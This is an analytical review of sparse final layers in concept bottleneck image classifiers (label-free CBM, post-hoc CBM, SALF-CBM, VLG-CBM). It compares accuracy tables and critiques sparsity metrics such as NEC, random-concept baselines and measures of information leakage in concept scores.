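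The concept layer then stays fixed while GLM-SAGA fits the final layer to the standardized concept scores with an elastic net penalty (α = 0.99). The paper's formula omits the square on the L2 term, but GLM-SAGA penalizes the squared weights.

Wong and colleagues had chosen λ by validation accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues chose it by counting: they took a λ that left 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, because decisions were still interpretable at this level and accuracy was still good. As a result, all five of their datasets have about the same number of weights per class, but very different shares of nonzero weights:

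| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Share of weights at 25 to 35 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 128 | 20–27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 824 | 3–4% |
| CUB | 200 | 211 | 12–17% |
| Places365 | 365 | 2,202 | 1.1–1.6% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,505 | 0.6–0.8% |

The paper gives the share of nonzero weights as 0.7 to 15%. CIFAR-10 doesn't fit both this range and the figure of 25 to 35 weights per class, because 15% of its 128 concepts is only 19 weights per class. Either the CIFAR-10 layer was sparser than the others or the stated percentage range excludes it.

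### Sparse concept scores and sparse backbone features

Oikarinen and colleagues also fitted sparse layers directly to the backbone's unnamed features, again with 25 to 35 weights per class. Together with their dense layers, this gives four accuracies per dataset, so we can calculate how much accuracy sparsity loses separately for features and for concept scores.

| Dataset | Backbone trained on | Features, dense | Features, sparse | Cost | Concepts, dense | Concepts, sparse | Cost |
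|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP's data | 88.80% | 82.96% | 5.84 | 87.50% | 86.40% | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP's data | 70.10% | 58.34% | 11.76 | 67.93% | 65.13% | 2.80 |
| Places365 | ImageNet | 48.56% | 38.46% | 10.10 | 48.25% | 43.68% | 4.57 |
| CUB | CUB | 76.70% | 75.96% | 0.74 | 74.25% | 74.31% | −0.06 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% | 1.78 | 74.09% | 71.95% | 2.14 |

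The accuracies of the sparse concept models are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.29 points, so the tiny gain on CUB is within the variation between runs.

A sparse layer is 3.4 to 6.8 points more accurate on concept scores than on features for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365, but 1.7 points less accurate for CUB and 2.4 points less for ImageNet. Oikarinen and colleagues call the sparse accuracies comparable and conclude that the bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy, but that conclusion averages the gains and losses together.

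The difference follows the backbone's training data. A network trained on ImageNet learns its features together with a linear layer that has to separate the ImageNet classes, so a few features carry a lot of information about each class. The features also contain a good deal of information about the scenes in Places365, since the dense layer reaches 48.56% accuracy, but this information is probably spread over many of them. Suppose recognizing a laundromat takes the sum of a hundred features, each with a weight of 0.1. A layer limited to 30 weights per class can't compute that sum, but it needs only one weight if a concept score happens to equal the sum.

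A concept score can do this because it is a weighted sum of all the backbone's features, and training does not penalize the weights in the concept layer. The sparse final layer therefore uses about 30 concepts per class but still draws on every feature. GPT-3 also generated the concepts for these specific classes, so many of the sums should be useful. Oikarinen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the results on all five datasets.

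If it is right, some of the advantage could come from mixing the features, whether or not the mixtures mean anything. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) compared trained concept layers with random ones on CIFAR-100. As they added random scores, accuracy climbed towards that of the network without a bottleneck. The label-free model and its relatives did only marginally better than the same number of random scores.

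Meaningless concept scores can still give high accuracy. If the features lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace and there are at least $m$ random scores, a classifier can recover the original features exactly and apply the network's own final layer to them. This normally requires most of the scores for every class, so a limit of 30 weights per class should make it much harder. High accuracy is therefore somewhat better evidence for the concepts when the final layer is sparse.

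By the same reasoning, the accuracy lost to the bottleneck on ImageNet looks odd. The concept layer there turns 2,048 features into 4,505 scores. If the scores together preserve all the information in the features, a dense final layer could undo the concept layer and match the standard network's 76.13%. The dense layer reached 74.09%, so at least some of the two-point gap may come from how the layers were trained, not from information missing from the concepts. On CUB, the concept layer has to discard information because it replaces the 512 features of a ResNet-18 with 211 scores.

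### How the concept list affects the fit

Oikarinen and colleagues retrained the ImageNet model with one filter switched off at a time. Accuracy hardly moved, with one exception:

| Filter left out | Concepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,380 | 71.89% |
| Length | 5,347 | 71.88% |
| Similarity to class names | 4,671 | 71.93% |
| Similarity to other concepts | 6,515 | 70.90%, less sparse |
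| Presence in the training images | 4,478 | 71.92% |
| Accuracy of the concept layer | 4,462 | 71.88% |
| All five | 9,087 | Ran out of memory |

With 6,515 concepts, they could not make the layer sparse enough, and the denser layer they report was still a point less accurate. They suspect that GLM-SAGA finds worse solutions when there are too many concepts. That is plausible, because a layer with more concepts to choose from and more nonzero weights should be able to do at least as well as the original.

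The number of concepts may not fully explain the failure, since the run with 5,347 concepts went normally. The failed run differed in that its extra concepts were near-duplicates, which the filter would have removed for having a text similarity above 0.9 to another concept. Near-duplicates leave the loss nearly flat in some directions, which can slow the solver down. Adding 2,000 unrelated concepts instead would separate the two causes, but nobody ran that test.

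The filters affect which concepts the sparse layer uses more than they affect its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the model without any filters was slightly more accurate than the filtered one (86.56% against 86.26%). However, its three largest weights for "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car", with a small weight on "a bed", which appears in none of the images. The filtered model's largest weights were on concepts such as four wheels and a steering wheel. An L1 penalty favours concepts that predict the class with the least total weight, and a concept that restates the class name does this best.

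A sparse layer's list of concepts also depends on chance. Running GPT-3 again to generate concepts for ImageNet produced 4,380 instead of 4,523 and almost the same accuracy (71.89% against 71.95%), but the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could be quite different. For example, both versions explained one photograph partly with "wipes" and "toiletries", but gave them different contributions. The 30 or so concepts used for a class are therefore one workable selection among many.

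The source of the concept list can matter much more. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with ConceptNet, a public database of facts about everyday words, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.5 points on four datasets, but on CUB it fell to 2.19%. ConceptNet has no entries for names like "Groove billed Ani", so they had to look up the words of each name separately, which produced a concept list too poor for any choice of λ to fix.

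### Editing the weights by hand

With about 35 nonzero weights per class, a person can read a class's whole row of $W$ and question individual weights. Oikarinen and colleagues tried this on the ImageNet model, sorting its mistakes by cause: a wrong or ambiguous label, a missing concept, a wrong concept score, or a wrong weight in the final layer. Their edits address mistakes where the label and the scores look right, so only the weights can be at fault.

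In one of these, the model took a hamper for a shopping basket. Among the highest concept scores was "made of rope or string". After a little research they found that hampers are woven more often than shopping baskets, so this concept should favour the hamper. An edit adds $\Delta w$ to the concept's weight for the correct class and subtracts it from the weight for the wrong class. If the wrong class leads by $\Delta a$, the concept's score is $s_j$ and the correct class should win by a margin $m$, then

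$$\Delta w = \frac{\Delta a + m}{2 s_j}.$$

As an invented example, a lead of 1.2, a margin of 0.3 and a score of 3.0 give $\Delta w = 0.25$. This is a substantial change, since the largest weights in the model are usually between 0.5 and 1. The edit also affects other images, moving one with a rope score of 1.0 half a point towards "hamper" relative to "shopping basket", and one with a score of −1.0 half a point the other way. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore look for concepts that score high in the image being corrected but rarely matter in others, and they recommend checking each edit on validation data.

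They made five edits, which changed 10 of the layer's 4.5 million weights. The edits corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy on the 50,000 validation images from 71.98% to 72.02%. The researchers point out that the edits affect only ten classes, which have 500 validation images in total, so the net gain of 21 correct predictions is 4.2% of those images. This calculation attributes the whole gain to those 500 images, but the edits can also change whether the model assigns images from other classes to one of the ten.

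The five edits are a nice demonstration, but weak evidence that the method would improve a model in use. They are the edits that helped in what the paper calls a quick exploration, and the reported gain was measured on the same validation images that were used to identify them. A fair test would choose the edits first and then measure their effect on new images. The arithmetic works equally well on a dense layer, but sparsity makes the mistake easier to find because there are few weights to inspect.

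*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) had earlier tested editing more thoroughly, using models trained on deliberately flawed data. In one case, all training photographs of tables also contained a dog, while the test photographs did not. Across ten such cases, the models averaged 65.6% accuracy on the test images. Setting the misleading concept's weight to zero raised this to 68.6%, and also scaling up the class's remaining positive weights to make up for the lost one raised it to 75.0%. Retraining on images like the test images gave 85.9%, but editing doesn't need such images.

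In those ten cases the experimenters knew which concept was misleading. They also gave nine similar cases to 30 volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, without telling them about the flaw. The volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and removed the ones that seemed wrong. On average, they spent 34 seconds per case and removed three to four concepts. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while removing the same number of concepts at random from the ten lowered it to 60.4%. Choosing the removals with the help of the test data raised accuracy to 74.0%, so the volunteers achieved most of the possible gain using only the concept names.

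Such edits help most when the training data have a flaw that a person can recognize. The ImageNet model had no planted flaw, which may be why five careful edits changed it so little.

### What crowd workers thought of the concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and added them to the paper after publishing it at a conference.

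In the first, workers saw the ten validation images with the highest score for a concept and rated from 1 to 5 how well the concept's name described them. Three workers rated each of the 4,505 concepts in the ImageNet model. For comparison, workers also rated the names that CLIP-Dissect, an automatic labelling method, gave to the 2,048 features of the ResNet-50 backbone. Concept names scored 3.91 on average and feature names 3.65. Workers agreed or strongly agreed with the name in 76.4% of ratings for concepts and 65.2% for features.

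Four of the paper's authors repeated the task on 100 concepts and 100 features each, without knowing which model they came from. They gave lower ratings, averaging 3.66 for concepts and 3.30 for features, but the order was the same. The gap is modest given the concepts' advantage. Training had fitted each concept score to its name, and a filter had already removed those that fitted badly, whereas every backbone feature was given the best name CLIP-Dissect could find.

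In the second experiment, mentioned earlier, workers chose between two models' lists of five concepts for the same prediction. The experiment compared the label-free model with its own dense version, the standard network, and the standard network with a sparse final layer. It used 350 images that all four models had classified correctly. Three workers judged each image for each pair of models, making 3,150 judgments in total.

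Workers preferred the label-free model's list to the standard network's in 64.2% of comparisons, and to the sparse standard network's in 65.2%. Many answers were careless, so Oikarinen and colleagues also calculated the figures without workers who had contradicted themselves at least once, and got 74.4% and 78.8%.

A sparse final layer gave the standard network no advantage, and it made just as little difference for the label-free model. When asked for their reasons, workers chose relevance to the image 80% of the time and informativeness about 30% of the time.

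The ratings in the first experiment cover only the images where a concept scores highest. The final layer uses the scores for every image, and these may be unreliable outside the top ten. Schmalwasser and colleagues checked this on synthetic images of single objects, such as a red striped square, whose true shape, colour and texture are known. They trained a label-free model with concept labels from CLIP. Its concept scores were only 56% accurate, yet its final layer classified 99% of the images correctly. When they replaced the learned final layer with the correct rule for deriving classes from concepts, classification accuracy dropped to 54%.

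The learned layer evidently used scores that did not match their names. This mismatch comes from consistent mistakes in the labels, such as CLIP giving a high "boat" score to any image with water, because the concept layer learns those mistakes too. Random mistakes do not cause it. When a random 25% of the true labels were made wrong, concept accuracy and accuracy with the correct rule were both 98%. CLIP may do better on ImageNet, since simple shapes on a white background are unlike most photographs. Still, a model can have high accuracy and a short list of plausible concept names even when the names are wrong.

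### The elastic-net layer of post-hoc models

The post-hoc model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues had a similar final layer before the label-free model did. It places a concept layer on a finished network, learned either from labelled example images (50 with each concept and 50 without) or from CLIP's text embeddings of the concept names. The final layer also uses an elastic net with α = 0.99, but it divides the penalty by the number of weights:

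$$\text{loss} + \frac{\lambda}{N_c K}\left(\alpha\|W\|_1 + (1-\alpha)\|W\|_2^2\right),$$

with $N_c$ concepts and $K$ classes. The penalty then depends on the average size of a weight and not on the total, so one value of λ gives a penalty of similar size for small and large layers.

The same λ does not give similar sparsity when the number of concepts changes. A weight stays at zero if the slope of the loss there is at most $\lambda\alpha/(N_c K)$, and this threshold falls as concepts are added. For CIFAR-100, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used λ = 2. The threshold is about 0.00012 with their 170 labelled concepts and would be 0.00004 with 527 concepts from CLIP, so a slope about a third as large would be enough to make a weight nonzero. They tuned λ separately for each dataset on validation images, and their accuracy tables omit the number of nonzero weights.

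They fitted the layer with SGDClassifier, a general-purpose stochastic gradient solver in scikit-learn, for at most 5,000 steps. SGDClassifier fits the layer for one value of λ at a time instead of for a whole sequence of values.

The table compares the two models. Oikarinen and colleagues quote figures for the post-hoc model that differ from those in the current version of its paper, presumably because they used an earlier version.

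| Dataset and concepts | Full network | Post-hoc | Post-hoc, as quoted | Label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, labelled | 88.8% | 77.7% | 70.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10, named only | 88.8% | 83.3% | 84.5% | 86.40% |
| CIFAR-100, labelled | 70.1% | 52.0% | 43.2% | – |
| CIFAR-100, named only | 70.1% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 65.13% |
| CUB, labelled | 61.2% | 58.8% | 59.6% | 74.31% |

With the current figures, the label-free model's lead over the post-hoc model on CIFAR-100 shrinks from nine points to five. The final layer may explain little of that difference, because the label-free model also uses more concepts (824 versus 527) and we don't know how sparse the post-hoc model's final layer is.

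The lead of more than 15 points on CUB is misleading. Both groups took a ResNet-18 trained on CUB from the same public collection, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured its accuracy at 61.2% and Oikarinen and colleagues at 76.70%. Neither group explains the discrepancy. Each concept bottleneck model scores 2.4 points below the ResNet-18 accuracy that its own group measured.

These figures don't isolate how much accuracy the post-hoc model loses to sparsity, because its tables include no dense layer on the same concept scores. To recover accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a second linear layer that takes the backbone's features as input and corrects the concept model's class scores. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 with CLIP's concepts to 69.1%, close to the original model's 70.1%. However, the correction has no named concepts, so the sparse weights explain only part of the class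 score. The edits also helped less with the correction in place. In the ten planted cases, removing a misleading concept and rescaling the rest gained 5.8 points with the correction and 9.3 without it.

### SALF-CBM: the same layer on better scores

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, kept the label-free model's final layer and changed its inputs. Their model, SALF-CBM, scores each concept at 49 positions in the image. To get training labels for a position, they draw a red circle around it and use CLIP to score how well the concept fits, since CLIP tends to attend to whatever is circled. The model then pools the 49 values into one score per concept, and GLM-SAGA fits an elastic-net layer to these scores, with α and λ taken from the label-free model.

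| Dataset | Label-free, dense | Label-free, sparse | Cost | SALF-CBM, dense | SALF-CBM, sparse | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 74.25% | 74.31% | −0.06 | 76.21% | 74.35% | 1.86 |
| Places365 | 48.25% | 43.68% | 4.57 | 49.38% | 46.73% | 2.65 |
| ImageNet | 74.09% | 71.95% | 2.14 | 76.26% | 75.32% | 0.94 |

The accuracy loss falls by more than half on ImageNet and by about two fifths on Places365. The sparse ImageNet model is also a percentage point more accurate than a sparse layer on the backbone's own features (74.35%). The label-free model was never more accurate than such a layer on a dataset the backbone had trained on. Benou and Riklin Raviv take the small gap on ImageNet as a sign that a sparse set of concepts captures nearly everything the model needs.

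That conclusion depends on how many weights the sparse layer has, which they do not report. Reusing λ does not hold that number constant, because the scores are different and so is the number of concepts (370 instead of 211 on CUB, and 4,741 instead of 4,505 on ImageNet). If the new scores predict the classes better, more of them may pass the same threshold, and part of the smaller accuracy loss would then come from a less sparse layer. Comparing layers with equal numbers of weights would settle whether the conclusion holds.

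On CUB, the sparse SALF-CBM and the sparse label-free model are practically tied. SALF-CBM loses accuracy when made sparse only because its dense version doesn't overfit the way the dense label-free model seems to. The sparse SALF-CBM's 74.35% is the best result from a search over circle sizes and grids, and another setting gave 73.36%. On ImageNet the same search ranged from 74.17% to 75.32%, so even the worst setting beat the label-free model by more than two points.

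The dense SALF-CBM slightly outperforms the standard network on ImageNet (76.26% against 76.13%) and Places365 (49.38% against 48.56%). If the pooling is a plain average, this gain would come from better training of the same kind of classifier rather than from information added by the concepts. Each concept score would still be essentially a weighted sum of the backbone's pooled features, so a dense layer on top could compute little that the standard network's final layer could not.

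## VLG-CBM: comparing models at five concepts per class

The label-free model keeps 25 to 35 weights per class, while the papers on the post-hoc model and SALF-CBM do not report a number. Srivastava and colleagues argue that accuracies measured under such different conditions cannot be used to rank concept models. They consider it a more serious problem that a model can be accurate even if its concepts mean nothing. The LM4CV paper had already reported that a random set of concepts came close to a carefully chosen one as the number of concepts grew. Srivastava and colleagues prove a theorem that explains this and propose comparing models at a fixed number of concepts per class. They also introduce VLG-CBM, which stays accurate with only five concepts per class.

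### Why random concept scores predict the class

A linear classifier on the backbone's features gives a class the score $f(z) = w^\top z + b$. Suppose that the concept layer consists of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and produces $k$ scores. How closely can a linear final layer on those scores copy $f$? If the backbone has $d$ features, the average squared error of the best copy satisfies

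$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|_2^2 & \text{if } k < d \\[1ex] 0 & \text{if } k \ge d. \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction and is unrelated to the penalty strength λ. For a ResNet-18, which has 512 features, the bound falls to half its starting value with 256 random concepts and to zero with 512.

In the proof, each random concept score measures the features along one random direction. By weighting the scores, the final layer can build any combination of these $k$ directions, so it can reproduce all of $w$ except the part at right angles to the space they span. Because all directions are equally likely, that space contains on average a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$, and the remaining $1 - k/d$ is missed. The missing part can change the class score by at most $\lambda_{\max}$ per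 unit of squared length, and the bias corrects any error in the mean. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the random directions almost surely span the whole space, and the final layer can undo the concept layer exactly. For several classes, the same argument applies to each class score, and the errors are added up.

The theorem concerns dense final layers, since rebuilding $w$ normally takes a nonzero weight on every random score. If a class could use only five random scores, fixed in advance, they would recover about 1% of the squared length of $w$ for a ResNet-18, by the same argument with $k = 5$. A sparse solver does better because it can pick the best five from hundreds, but the theorem gives no bound for that case.

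The bound also concerns squared error in the class scores, not accuracy. A classifier is right whenever the correct class has the highest score, so a copy with large errors may still pick the same classes as the original. The bound can also overestimate how many random scores are needed, because fewer than $d$ are enough when the features lie in a smaller subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues extend the argument to features on a curved surface, but recovering those features may take a more flexible classifier than a linear layer.

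### The number of effective concepts

Since random scores need many weights to do well, Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models when they have few. Their metric is the number of effective concepts, or NEC, which is the average number of nonzero final-layer weights per class. With $C$ classes and $k$ concepts,

$$\text{NEC}(W) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{W_{ij} \neq 0\}.$$

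The inner sum counts the nonzero weights in one row of $W$. Here is an invented layer with three classes and four concepts:

| Class | Red head | Webbed feet | Hooked bill | Long tail | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Duck | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Eagle | 0 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 3 |

The model's NEC is (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2, although it uses all four concepts in total. The eagle's weight of 0.01 on a long tail adds as much to the NEC as the duck's weight of 0.9 on webbed feet. A dense layer's NEC equals its number of concepts, so a dense layer on the same four concepts would have an NEC of 4.

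ANEC-5 is a model's accuracy at NEC 5. Srivastava and colleagues chose 5 so that a person could inspect every concept behind a decision. ANEC-avg is the model's average accuracy at NEC 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

To bring a sparse layer to NEC 5, VLG-CBM follows the regularization path that GLM-SAGA computes, with 50 penalty strengths from $\lambda_{\max}$ (the strength at which all weights are zero) down to $\lambda_{\max}/500$. Each strength is about 12% smaller than the one before, so the path will rarely contain a layer with exactly five weights per class. VLG-CBM therefore takes the layer with the closest NEC and sets its smallest weights to zero until the count is exact. On CUB, NEC 5 means 1,000 nonzero weights for 200 species, so if the closest layer had 1,080, VLG-CBM would remove the 80 smallest.

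The procedure does not refit the remaining weights, so ANEC-5 reflects any accuracy lost to the L1 penalty's shrinkage. Some models might do noticeably better with the same five concepts and refitted weights.

Individual classes can also have more or fewer nonzero weights than the average of five. Srivastava and colleagues plotted the number per class for VLG-CBM on CUB and Places365. Most classes had about five, and a small number had more.

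### How VLG-CBM gets its concept scores

VLG-CBM has the same kind of final layer as the label-free model but different training labels for the concepts. A language model lists visual features for each class, and Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, looks for them in each training image. If the detector draws a box around "a red head" with a confidence above 0.15, the image gets a 1 for that concept, and otherwise a 0. VLG-CBM drops concepts that never get a box, including many that no photograph could show, such as "loud music".

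The concept layer learns to predict these yes-or-no labels. Sometimes the training image is a crop of a single box, so the layer learns to recognize the concept without its surroundings. Compared with human annotations on CUB, the detector found 97% of the concepts that were present, and 72% of its detections were correct. For each image, the detector looks only for the concepts listed for the image's true class, so the labels carry some information about the class.

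### Accuracy at NEC 5

Srivastava and colleagues compared VLG-CBM with three earlier models and a random concept layer. LaBo selects concepts that a language model has written and uses CLIP's similarity between image and text as the score. LM4CV learns a small number of directions in CLIP's space and names each after the nearest concept. Neither works with backbones other than CLIP, so some comparisons include only the label-free model and the random layer. Each cell gives ANEC-5 first and ANEC-avg second, in percent:

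| Dataset and backbone | Random | LM4CV | LaBo | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55 / 77.45 | 53.72 / 69.02 | 78.69 / 82.05 | 84.05 / 85.43 | 88.55 / 88.63 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52 / 47.21 | 14.64 / 36.70 | 44.82 / 55.18 | 56.52 / 62.24 | 65.73 / 66.48 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04 / 39.63 | 3.77 / 26.65 | 24.27 / 45.53 | 52.88 / 62.24 | 59.74 / 62.70 |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37 / 40.13 | 3.63 / 15.25 | 41.97 / 59.27 | 31.35 / 52.70 | 60.38 / 66.03 |
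| CUB, trained on CUB | 68.91 / 73.44 | – | – | 53.51 / 69.11 | 75.79 / 75.82 |
| ImageNet, trained on ImageNet | 41.49 / 61.97 | – | – | 60.30 / 67.92 | 73.15 / 73.98 |

The CLIP backbone and the network trained on ImageNet are both ResNet-50s, and the network trained on CUB is a ResNet-18. On Places365, with the ImageNet backbone, VLG-CBM reaches about 42% on both ANEC-5 and ANEC-avg, while the random layer reaches 17.57% and 28.62%. VLG-CBM's leads over the label-free model are smallest on this dataset, at 4.27 points for ANEC-5 and 0.45 for ANEC-avg. Srivastava and colleagues did not repeat their runs to estimate random variation, so the 0.45-point lead could be noise.

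VLG-CBM loses very little accuracy as its final layer gets sparser. On CUB with the CUB-trained backbone, its accuracy at five weights per class is 0.03 points below its average over the six sparsity levels, compared with 15.6 points for the label-free model. On four of the five datasets, VLG-CBM with five weights per class is more accurate than the label-free model with 25 to 35 weights per class, for example by 1.2 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CUB. The exception is Places365, where the label-free model reached 43.68%.

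The table has no dense version of VLG-CBM, so we cannot calculate the accuracy cost of its sparse layer, but the backbone's accuracy gives a rough ceiling. On CUB the standard network reaches 76.70%, which leaves at most about 0.9 points for the bottleneck loss and the accuracy cost together, unless a dense layer on the concept scores would beat the network. The five-weight model and the standard network also both scored 69.83% on Waterbirds, a test set that places CUB's birds on backgrounds from Places365.

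The table gives the label-free model an ANEC-avg of 62.24% on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with the CLIP backbone, which looks suspicious. The latest version of the paper still has both entries. The CIFAR-100 entry fits the model's other results, which are 56.52% at NEC 5 and, in its original paper, 65.13% with 25 to 35 weights. The ImageNet entry is harder to check. The paper's abstract gives VLG-CBM's largest lead in ANEC-5 as 51.09 points, which is its lead over LM4CV on CIFAR-100, but the table shows larger leads on ImageNet and CUB. The ImageNet and CUB columns may therefore have been added later, and a copying error could have been made then.

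If the entry is correct, the label-free model averages 64.1% on ImageNet over NEC 10 to 30, compared with 63.3% for VLG-CBM. VLG-CBM's narrow lead in ANEC-avg would then come entirely from NEC 5, and someone willing to read ten or more concepts per class might prefer the older label-free model.

### The random layer that beat a trained one

Srivastava and colleagues take the random layer's low accuracy at NEC 5 as a sign that the metric controls leakage. This interpretation fits most of the table, but not the CUB results with the backbone trained on CUB, which they do not discuss. In that case, the random layer reaches 68.91% with five weights per class, while the label-free model reaches 53.51%. The random scores have no meaning, so every correct prediction above chance comes from leakage.

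The accuracy of a random layer depends on the backbone. With the CLIP backbone, the same number of random scores (512) gives only 25.37% on CUB. On ImageNet, switching from CLIP to a network trained on ImageNet raises the random layer's accuracy from 18.04% to 41.49%, with 4,096 random scores in both cases. A network trained to tell 200 bird species apart gives photographs of the same species similar features, so almost any direction through its feature space separates some species from the others. The solver can then pick, for each species, the few random scores that best set it apart. This explanation is untested, but it fits all four results.

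The random layer's large pool of scores probably also helps. There are about 290 billion ways to choose five scores out of 512, and the solver makes a separate choice for every class. The label-free model originally had 211 concepts on CUB, so its solver had fewer options. NEC limits how many scores a class uses but not how many it can choose from. A stricter control would give the random layer as many scores as the model it is compared with.

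The reason the label-free model does so badly here is less clear. It reaches 74.31% accuracy with 25 to 35 weights, so its concept scores do contain information about species, but that information seems to be spread over many scores. Training fits the scores to CLIP's ratings, which may be similar for many bird concepts. Random directions would overlap less, which would help when a class can use only five concepts.

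For CUB with this backbone, an ANEC-5 of 60% or even 65% would not be evidence that a model's concepts are meaningful. VLG-CBM's 75.79% is 6.9 points above the random layer, compared with a lead of 35.0 points with the CLIP backbone. Its advantage over meaningless scores is real with both backbones, but there is little room for a larger lead with this one because the standard network itself is only 7.8 points above the random layer.

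### What a low NEC leaves uncontrolled

NEC limits how many scores a class can combine, so it works against leakage that is spread thinly over many scores, as leakage from a random layer usually is. It does not limit how much information a single score can carry.

Training does not limit this either, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains. Concept training rewards a score for predicting its concept but does not penalize it for carrying other information. For example, scores of 3 and 5 for "red head" may both mean that the head is certainly red, so the model can use the difference between them to distinguish two species.

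To measure the extra information, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some facts about each image from the list of concepts and used two networks to predict them. One network used only the true concepts, and the other used the true concepts plus the model's internal concept representations. The uncertainty reduction ratio is the share of the uncertainty about a withheld fact that the representations remove beyond what the true concepts explain. The table gives this ratio for withheld facts relevant to the class, along with class accuracy. The "minimal" model is their own. It penalizes information unrelated to the concept, and the table shows results for the strongest penalty.

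| Dataset | Ratio, standard network | Ratio, concept model | Ratio, minimal model | Accuracy, concept model | Accuracy, minimal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

Shapes3D consists of computer-generated images of simple objects, and the class is the object's shape. The concepts were factors such as the object's colour, which give little information about its shape, but the ordinary concept model identified the shape every time. When the penalty removed the extra information from the concept scores, accuracy fell to 30%. A small set of concept scores can therefore leak nearly everything the classifier needs. However, these models learned concepts and classes jointly, which encourages leakage more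 than VLG-CBM's separate training does. On photographs, the penalty lowered accuracy by only three to four points.

A more direct measure comes from Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. They define leakage as the information that the predicted scores $\hat c$ carry about the class $y$ once the true concepts $c$ are known:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

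The first term is the uncertainty about the class given the true concepts, and the second is the uncertainty given both the true concepts and the scores. If these were 1.0 and 0.4 bits, the leakage would be 0.6 bits. To estimate them, one trains a classifier on the true concepts and another on the concepts and scores together, then averages, for each classifier, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class.

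Makonnen and colleagues tested the estimate on artificial data in which they could set the amount of leakage. It followed the true trend best when the classifiers were XGBoost models, which combine many small decision trees. With other classifiers and little data, the estimate was sometimes negative because the classifier with more inputs did worse, although the true quantity cannot be negative. Estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. Makonnen and colleagues suggest that a smaller bottleneck may increase the potential for leakage, which would count against the idea that fewer concepts mean less leakage. However, they varied the size of the concept layer and not the number of weights per class, so they did not test the effect of NEC.

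The LEAK score in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* comes closer to doing so, because it examines what a handful of scores can predict. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, weakest first. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, one linear classifier predicts the class from the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another predicts it from the model's scores for them. If the scores do better (measured by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms), the difference counts as leakage:

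$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{k\,Z}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell,\,0),$$

where $Z$ scales the maximum to 1. The first few concepts should be nearly useless, so if a classifier does well on their scores, the scores must contain something else. The study applied this and other quality measures to LaBo, the label-free model and VLG-CBM, using expert concept lists, and found no strong correlation between a model's accuracy and the quality of its concepts.

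Other measures also test for information about the wrong concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) has separate scores for the extra information that concept scores contain about the class and about each other. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two impurity scores, one of which measures how well a concept can be predicted from the scores of concepts that should be unrelated to it. This leakage is a particular problem for short explanations. If the score for "hooked bill" also encodes whether the head is red, the prediction for a class can depend on the red head without any weight on that concept, and the list of five concepts will leave it out.

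Sparsity may even favour leaky scores, for the same reason that the L1 penalty favoured concepts that restate the class name. If so, lowering NEC would reduce the number of scores each class uses but raise their average leakage. One could check this by calculating the leakage of only the scores with nonzero weights at several NEC levels.

Such a check needs true concept labels, which models with machine-written concepts lack. Even CUB, a standard labelled dataset, has errors and gaps in its concept labels. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found that 72 of the 123 papers on concept models they reviewed used CUB. As an alternative, they built artificial datasets in which the true concepts and the rule connecting them to the class are known, including one of robots with nine body parts.

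### Keeping only the top five weights

A common way to shorten an explanation is to train a model without a strict limit on the number of concepts and show only its top five. The pruning test on CUB, mentioned earlier, shows that such lists can leave out concepts that strongly affect the model's predictions. Keeping only the five largest weights per class changed 49.21% of the label-free model's predictions, 81.40% of LaBo's and 98.34% of LM4CV's, but only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's at NEC 5.

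The design of the test nearly guarantees the figure for VLG-CBM. The model's final layer already had five weights per class on average, so pruning affected only the classes with more than five, and it removed the smallest weights in those classes. The other models had no such limit. The test therefore supports training with a low NEC, but it doesn't show that VLG-CBM's concepts are better.

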